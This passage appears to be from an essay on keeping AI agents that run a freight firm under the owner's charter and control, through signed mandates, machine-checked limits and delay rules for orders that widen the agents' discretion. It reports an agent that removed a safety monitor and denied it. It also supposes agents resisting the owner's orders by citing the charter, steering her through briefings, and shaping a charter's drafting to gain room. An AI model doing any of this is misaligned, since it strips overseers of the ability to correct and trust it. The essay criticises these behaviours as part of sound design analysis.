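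OpenAI has also tested how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often a model would break a spending limit. But even a very low failure rate makes a breach likely over enough decisions. If agents respected the debt clause in 99.9% of the decisions that touched it, and the decisions were independent, they would have about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a breach.

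An AI can also lose access to its charter during a long conversation. According to OpenAI's 2025 rules, a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process. The system then cuts parts of it and tries to keep the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know. The owner's charter therefore belongs in a file outside the conversation, which another program supplies with every task.

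Schrage's agent logs its own departures from the charter, but the log is of little use if the agent can leave things out. In October 2026, as Constantin reported, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Clauses that software can enforce

For some clauses, the owner can use a signed mandate instead of relying on the agents' memory or honesty. In September 2025, Google announced a protocol for payments by AI agents that uses such mandates. The customer uses a cryptographic key to sign a record of what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. The businesses handling the payment can check the terms and the signature, which no longer matches if the agent alters the amount.

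The freight firm's bank could similarly release money only against a mandate, signed by the owner, that caps borrowing at twice annual earnings and expires on December 31. The agents could then argue for a larger loan but could not take one out. However, a signature proves only that she authorized the loan. If the briefings persuade her to sign a new mandate for four times earnings, the larger loan will pass every check.

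Another alternative is a machine-checked contract. An engineer writes the clause as a formula, and a separate program tests each action against it before letting it proceed. For the debt limit, the formula might be:

(existing debt + new loan) ÷ earnings over the past twelve months ≤ 2

If the firm has $8 million of debt and $5 million of earnings, a new loan of $2.5 million would raise its ratio of debt to earnings to 2.1, and the program would block it. The program would do this every time, no matter how often the loan was requested. For some software, engineers can prove mathematically that no sequence of actions can break the rule.

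Such a proof covers the formula but not the accuracy of the figures used in it. If the agents recorded earnings of $6 million, the same loan would give a ratio of 1.75 and be allowed, so the earnings figure has to come from the accountant. The limit would not cover leased trucks unless the engineer had included leases in the formula.

Neither method can enforce a purpose such as keeping the firm safe or treating the drivers fairly. OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, suggest recording an agent's scope in a form with separate entries for the tools it may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend, plus a free-text entry for additional details. A program can check the spending limit exactly, but someone has to interpret the free text.

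The owner could avoid this by writing only numerical clauses, but the numbers would then be separated from the reasons for them. It seems best to let software enforce the numbers and leave judgments about their purpose to a person outside the firm.

### The danger of an agent that cites the charter

An AI system that is allowed to refuse its current principal's orders because of an old charter gains power over that principal. The system decides which clause applies, what it means and whether to mention it. A charter with fifty clauses could give the system grounds to resist almost any order, and the system could keep quiet about clauses that conflicted with its own plans.

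Suppose the owner finds the agents have been setting prices too low to win customers, and tells them to raise prices. The agents reply that the charter put them in charge of pricing, and that her settled judgment from eighteen months ago outranks her irritation today. They would be using the charter to resist her direction, even though she wrote it to keep the firm under her control.

The developers' rules aim to prevent this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fixed framework for resolving conflicts between instructions, so that a model doesn't have to choose which one deserves obedience. The 2025 Spec forbids models to pursue their own survival, accumulate resources for themselves or appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version also requires models to actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down.

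Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic gives human oversight a high priority because AI training is far from perfect. A model could turn out to have harmful values, and people need to be able to notice and correct this before it does serious damage. Claude should therefore not undermine people with the proper authority who act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop something, even if it is confident they are wrong. A model with harmful values could use an old charter to resist correction while appearing loyal.

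They report that teaching a model even a narrow behavior often affects its broader understanding of what it is. A developer who trained agents to refuse the owner whenever her charter supported a refusal might therefore end up with agents that consider themselves better judges of her wishes than she is.

These are good reasons not to let agents override a competent principal. But even agents that always obey the owner have power over her, because they write the briefings that shape her orders. Strict obedience to her latest order does not reduce that power, and it makes the power harder to see. The charter is still worth having if somebody can use it to limit that influence without giving the agents a new way to resist her.

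### Slowing an expansion but never a stop

The charter could slow any order that widened the organization's discretion, meaning what the agents may spend, borrow, sell or decide without asking, but never an order to stop or do less. The agents would wait for an outside review if the owner told them to borrow four times earnings, but they would stop borrowing immediately if she told them to.

This answers much of the objection. The agents could not use the charter to keep a power that the owner wanted to take away, so the dispute over prices would end as soon as she withdrew their authority to set them. At most, they could use the charter to keep things as they were for a while. The owner could also make changes to the waiting rule subject to the same wait. If the wait were ninety days, she would never be more than ninety days from complete control of her firm.

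The rule gets harder to apply when an order to stop one thing makes room for another:

| The owner's order | Effect on the agents' discretion | What the agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all new borrowing | Narrower | Obey at once |
| Borrow up to four times earnings | Wider | Wait for the review |
| Shut down the agents that set prices | Narrower | Obey at once |
| Stop sending the accounts to the outside accountant | Wider, because nobody outside can check them | Keep sending the accounts until the review is over |
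| Stop paying into the employee fund | Wider, if they can spend the money on something else | Stop the payments at once, but leave the money untouched until the review is over |

The order about the accountant is literally an order to stop something, but it removes a check on the agents, so its wording can't settle whether they should follow it. If the agents could persuade the owner to give orders like this one, a rule that favored every order to stop would help them escape supervision. The accountant should therefore get the accounts directly from the bank and the payroll company, so that the agents never have to disobey the owner to keep the check in place.

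The employee fund is a harder case. If the agents kept paying into it, they would be spending the owner's money after she had told them to stop, which is what the objection warns against. If they stopped and put the money toward the new loan, they would gain from a wish they may have produced in her. If they set the money aside, they would obey her order without gaining from it, but the employees would have to wait.

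Some orders to stop will do harm. If the owner angrily ordered the agents to stop all payments to the bank, the firm could default within weeks. The agents should warn her and then obey, because an exception for harmful stops would let them decide which stops were harmful. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells models to prepare for sudden interruptions when they plan irreversible steps, for example by saving backups and writing down how to reverse their actions. Stopping agents that work this way does much less harm.

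Even a short delay gives the agents some power if they can choose when to use it. They might send an order they dislike to review and let one they favor go straight through. The trigger should therefore be outside their control. The bank could start the ninety days whenever a request would push debt above twice earnings, whether or not the agents raised the matter. An outsider should also decide whether an order widens the agents' discretion, though finding a suitable one may be as hard for a firm as it is in psychiatric care.

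### An AI's part in drafting the charter

So far the charter has counted as the owner's independent view, but many owners would probably ask an AI system to help write one. If an owner drafted hers with the same agents that were about to run the firm, they would have influenced the baseline from the start. Even a perfect record of departures from the charter would then measure only how far the firm had moved from a starting point the agents had helped to choose.

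AI systems already help write documents of this kind. Claude's constitution (Askell et al.), which shapes the training of Claude models, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. This isn't necessarily bad, since a model may notice gaps or contradictions that people miss, and Anthropic discloses the models' role. But anyone who uses such a text to judge whether AI systems have stayed under human direction should know which parts came from people.

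Even a slight influence on a firm's charter could matter. Perhaps the owner first thought of limiting debt to 1.5 times earnings, and a drafting assistant suggested 2 as the more usual figure. If debt later reaches 4 times earnings, the firm has drifted by 2 from the charter but by 2.5 from her original figure. The assistant might also have suggested leaving out leases, or letting the agents decide what counts as an emergency. Each suggestion could be sensible advice, but they all happen to give the agents more room.

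Schrage's conditions for a charter's authority do not include independence from the agent, and probably should. The owner could write down her purposes and rough figures by hand before she consults any AI system. She could then use a system from a company with no part in running the firm, although models from different companies may share some tendencies. If she keeps every draft and notes who suggested each change, a later reader can see which clauses she proposed and which she merely accepted. A lawyer could then scrutinize any clause that benefits the agents and that the owner did not propose.

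A clause that an AI system proposed is as much the owner's as most of what people sign, provided she can explain it in her own words and would have accepted it from her accountant. If she can't explain it, it should have little force against her later wishes.

### The freight firm's charter, clause by clause

The owner's three clauses produce very different results under the overriding, delaying and measuring uses. In the table, she has ordered the agents to borrow four times earnings, close the employee fund and, in a new development, dismiss half the drivers. The delay is ninety days and includes a report from an outside accountant.

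| Clause | Overriding | Delaying | Measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at most twice annual earnings | The agents refuse the loan for as long as the clause stands | The bank holds the loan until she has the report and asks again | The agents borrow at once, and the record shows a debt of four against a limit of two |
| No layoffs without her signature | The layoffs go ahead, because she has signed | The layoffs go ahead, because she has signed | The layoffs go ahead, and the record shows no departure |
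| 30% of profit to the employee fund | The agents keep paying against her order | Payments stop, and the firm sets the money aside | Payments stop, and the record shows what the employees have lost |

Delay is the best of the three options for the debt clause. Overriding would keep the limit at two even if the accountant found a higher limit safe, and measuring would not stop the loan.

Delay also has a cost, which depends on how likely the loan is to be a mistake. Suppose the trucks would bring the firm $1 million if the loan is sound, and there is an even chance of losing them to another buyer within ninety days. An unsound loan would cost $6 million. If the accountant reliably spots unsound loans, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that this one is unsound exceeds roughly 8%. The owner would need to be very sure of the briefings to put the chance below that. If the accountant missed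 half of the unsound loans, waiting would be less valuable and the threshold would rise to about 14%.

The layoff clause doesn't protect the drivers under any of the three uses, because it requires only her signature. To protect them, she would have to rewrite it to require something the briefings can't supply. It could require her to meet the drivers' representatives two weeks before she signs, or require the ninety-day review before the firm dismisses more than 5% of its drivers in a year. Under the second version, an order to dismiss half of them would automatically go to review, and the record would show that it exceeded the limit by 45 percentage points.

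For the employee fund, the difference between delaying and measuring is small. If the firm makes $2 million a year in profit, the fund receives $600,000, or about $148,000 over ninety days. Setting that sum aside costs the firm little, and if the review finds that the drivers really would prefer higher wages, it can pay them the money as wages. Measuring alone might be enough, since the firm can repay a recorded sum later if it still has the cash. But the agents plan to put the money toward a loan that could leave the firm without the cash to do so.

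Overriding the owner is a poor choice for all three clauses, at least when the agents are the ones who refuse her. If she wants protections she cannot revoke, a loan agreement or an employee trust would serve her better, because it would give the power to refuse her to people who have a claim of their own.
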